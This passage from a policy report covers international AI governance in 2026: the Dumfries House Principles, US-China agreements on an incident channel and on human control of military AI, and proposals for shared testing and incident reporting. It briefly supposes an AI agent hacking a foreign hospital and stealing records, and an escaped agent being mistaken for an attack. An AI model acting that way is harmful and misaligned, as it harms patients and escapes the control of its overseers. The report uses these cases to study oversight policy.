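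A second British effort involves the companies directly. In September King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, and confidential discussions there and afterwards produced the Dumfries House Principles, published on December 4. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for caution at the frontier, and for people to remain accountable. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that they do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". The foundation, which ran the discussions, names Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others as participants but lists no signatories. An OpenAI executive welcomed the principles, though that does not commit the company to following them. Companies that have publicly praised human accountability may find it harder to oppose an incident-reporting rule later, but the document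 contains no requirements that a regulator could enforce.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

China and the United States are the two governments that could do most to make a global agreement work. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026 and urged safeguards for AI, while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

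Both governments put this in writing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November". Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. If an American AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital, the United States would have a channel to tell China but no stated duty to use it.

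Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unsettled. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the day they met.

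A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

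The wording leaves a great deal open, because it counts a person as involved in the decision whether they approve a list of a hundred targets in ten minutes or study each target for an hour. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a much narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its published account. The new understanding could cover far more weapons, but it is harder to hold either government to it until they explain how it works.

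America's allies were not part of these talks. They could see that an administration opposed to global rules would still make a direct arrangement with its main rival. They also had reason to worry about being left out. After Évian, *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) had already described global AI rules as increasingly shaped by American strategic interests. If Washington and Beijing decide what counts as an incident, other governments may have to accept a definition written for two military rivals. Australia, for example, would want any definition to cover the breach of its Medicare portal.

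Allies could also gain from the talks. A channel that prevents the two powers from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack would make every country safer, including those that never use it.

### Does divergence help or hurt?

According to one view, different national rules hinder any common standard and let companies and the US government deal with each country separately. The events of June 2026 support this. Britain and the EU sought access to Anthropic's models separately, so the US government did not have to answer a joint request from all its allies. The US government also negotiates chip licences for Gulf companies one deal at a time. Developers likewise negotiate separate memorandums with Britain and Singapore. Because each government sees only its own terms, it may concede more than it needs to.

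The opposing view is that it is useful for governments to try several rules because they do not yet know which ones work. Louis Brandeis, an American Supreme Court justice, made the classic argument in 1932, when he wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory for new policies. If every country had copied the EU's compute threshold, they would all now have to correct the same number. Different systems also preserve alternatives. If every ally had relied on American testing alone, nobody outside the United States could have checked a classified American assessment.

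Brandeis added that a state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition doesn't hold for frontier AI, because a model released under one country's weak rules can be used for attacks anywhere. Governments also learn little from each other's experiments unless they record the same facts. California and the EU define incidents differently, so a difference in the number of reports would reflect their definitions more than their safety.

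On the evidence so far, bargaining separately over access has hurt the allies more than having different legal duties. The duties overlap, and meeting them costs a frontier developer relatively little. A government that negotiates alone over access has much more to lose, since the other side may be the United States. Allies can therefore keep most of their legal differences while sharing information and negotiating together.

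### Steps that don't need identical laws

Regulators could accept each other's tests and still make their own decisions, as the EU and the United States do with drug factory inspections. Since 2019 each has accepted the other's inspections for most human medicines, but each still decides which drugs to approve. In the hypothetical example of 15 countries that each require their own £40 million test, accepting a single test would save a developer £560 million a year, minus the cost of sharing the results.

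Developers might then take their models to the most lenient tester, which would restart the race to the bottom. Countries could prevent this by setting a minimum standard or by assigning testers at random, as Anthropic has proposed for American assessors. Secrecy is a harder problem. The American cyber benchmark is classified, and a detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen could be dangerous. Testers could share their methods and conclusions with one another but withhold the most dangerous details.

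Countries could keep their own deadlines and fines for incident reporting but use a shared form that states which model was involved, what it did, which countries it affected and what the developer changed. The authority that receives a report would pass it to the affected governments. This would take little effort, and the G7 ministers' October discussion and Burnham's second guardrail both point towards it.

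But a government can pass on only the reports it receives. If the developer's home country does not require a report when nobody is hurt, a foreign hospital may not learn that its records were stolen. The agreement would need a minimum definition of an incident that includes unauthorised access to computers. The home government might also be reluctant to embarrass its own company, so developers should send the form directly to the affected country too.

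The trusted-partner scheme that the G7 discussed could guarantee that named banks, hospitals, power companies and testing institutes, along with their staff, keep access during an American restriction. It could also give them notice before a cut-off and let them use an older model while they switch. The American exemption for named organisations in June shows that selective access is technically possible.

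Washington has less reason to promise continued access, because it values the power to cut that access off. Allies could offer something in return, such as AISI's testing skills or Dutch and Japanese cooperation on chip-making equipment. A promise from one administration would still be weak protection, since a later letter from the Commerce Department could override it. A law passed by Congress would be more reliable but much harder to get.

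Importing countries matter far more to developers together than separately, as the invented British figures show. A developer that earns £800 million a year in Britain would leave rather than pay £940 million to change how it trains its models. That cost consists of £900 million for a special version and £40 million for compliance. If Britain and a country worth £400 million to the developer imposed the same rule, the developer could use one special version in both and pay another £40 million for compliance in the second country. It would then pay £980 million to keep £1,200 million in earnings, so it would stay.

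Combining their markets gives countries leverage over a company that is free to choose, but a developer must still obey an American export order. To influence Washington, a coalition would need something the US government wants, and its members would have to refuse separate deals. That is difficult because the United States could offer one country an exemption, which would weaken the coalition for the rest. Countries would then face the prisoner's dilemma again, this time over whether to accept a private deal instead of whether to waive tests.

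Canada has come closest to organising such a group. In early June 2026, before the ban on foreign access, it announced a plan to help middle powers and like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). After the ban, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". But a group formed to build an alternative supplier would still have to agree on what to demand jointly from existing suppliers.

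The EU avoids much of this problem because its members have given it the power to regulate their shared market, so France cannot offer OpenAI an exemption from the AI Act. Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to give up that much control. They could still discourage private deals by sharing test results, incident reports and spare compute only with countries that stay in the group.
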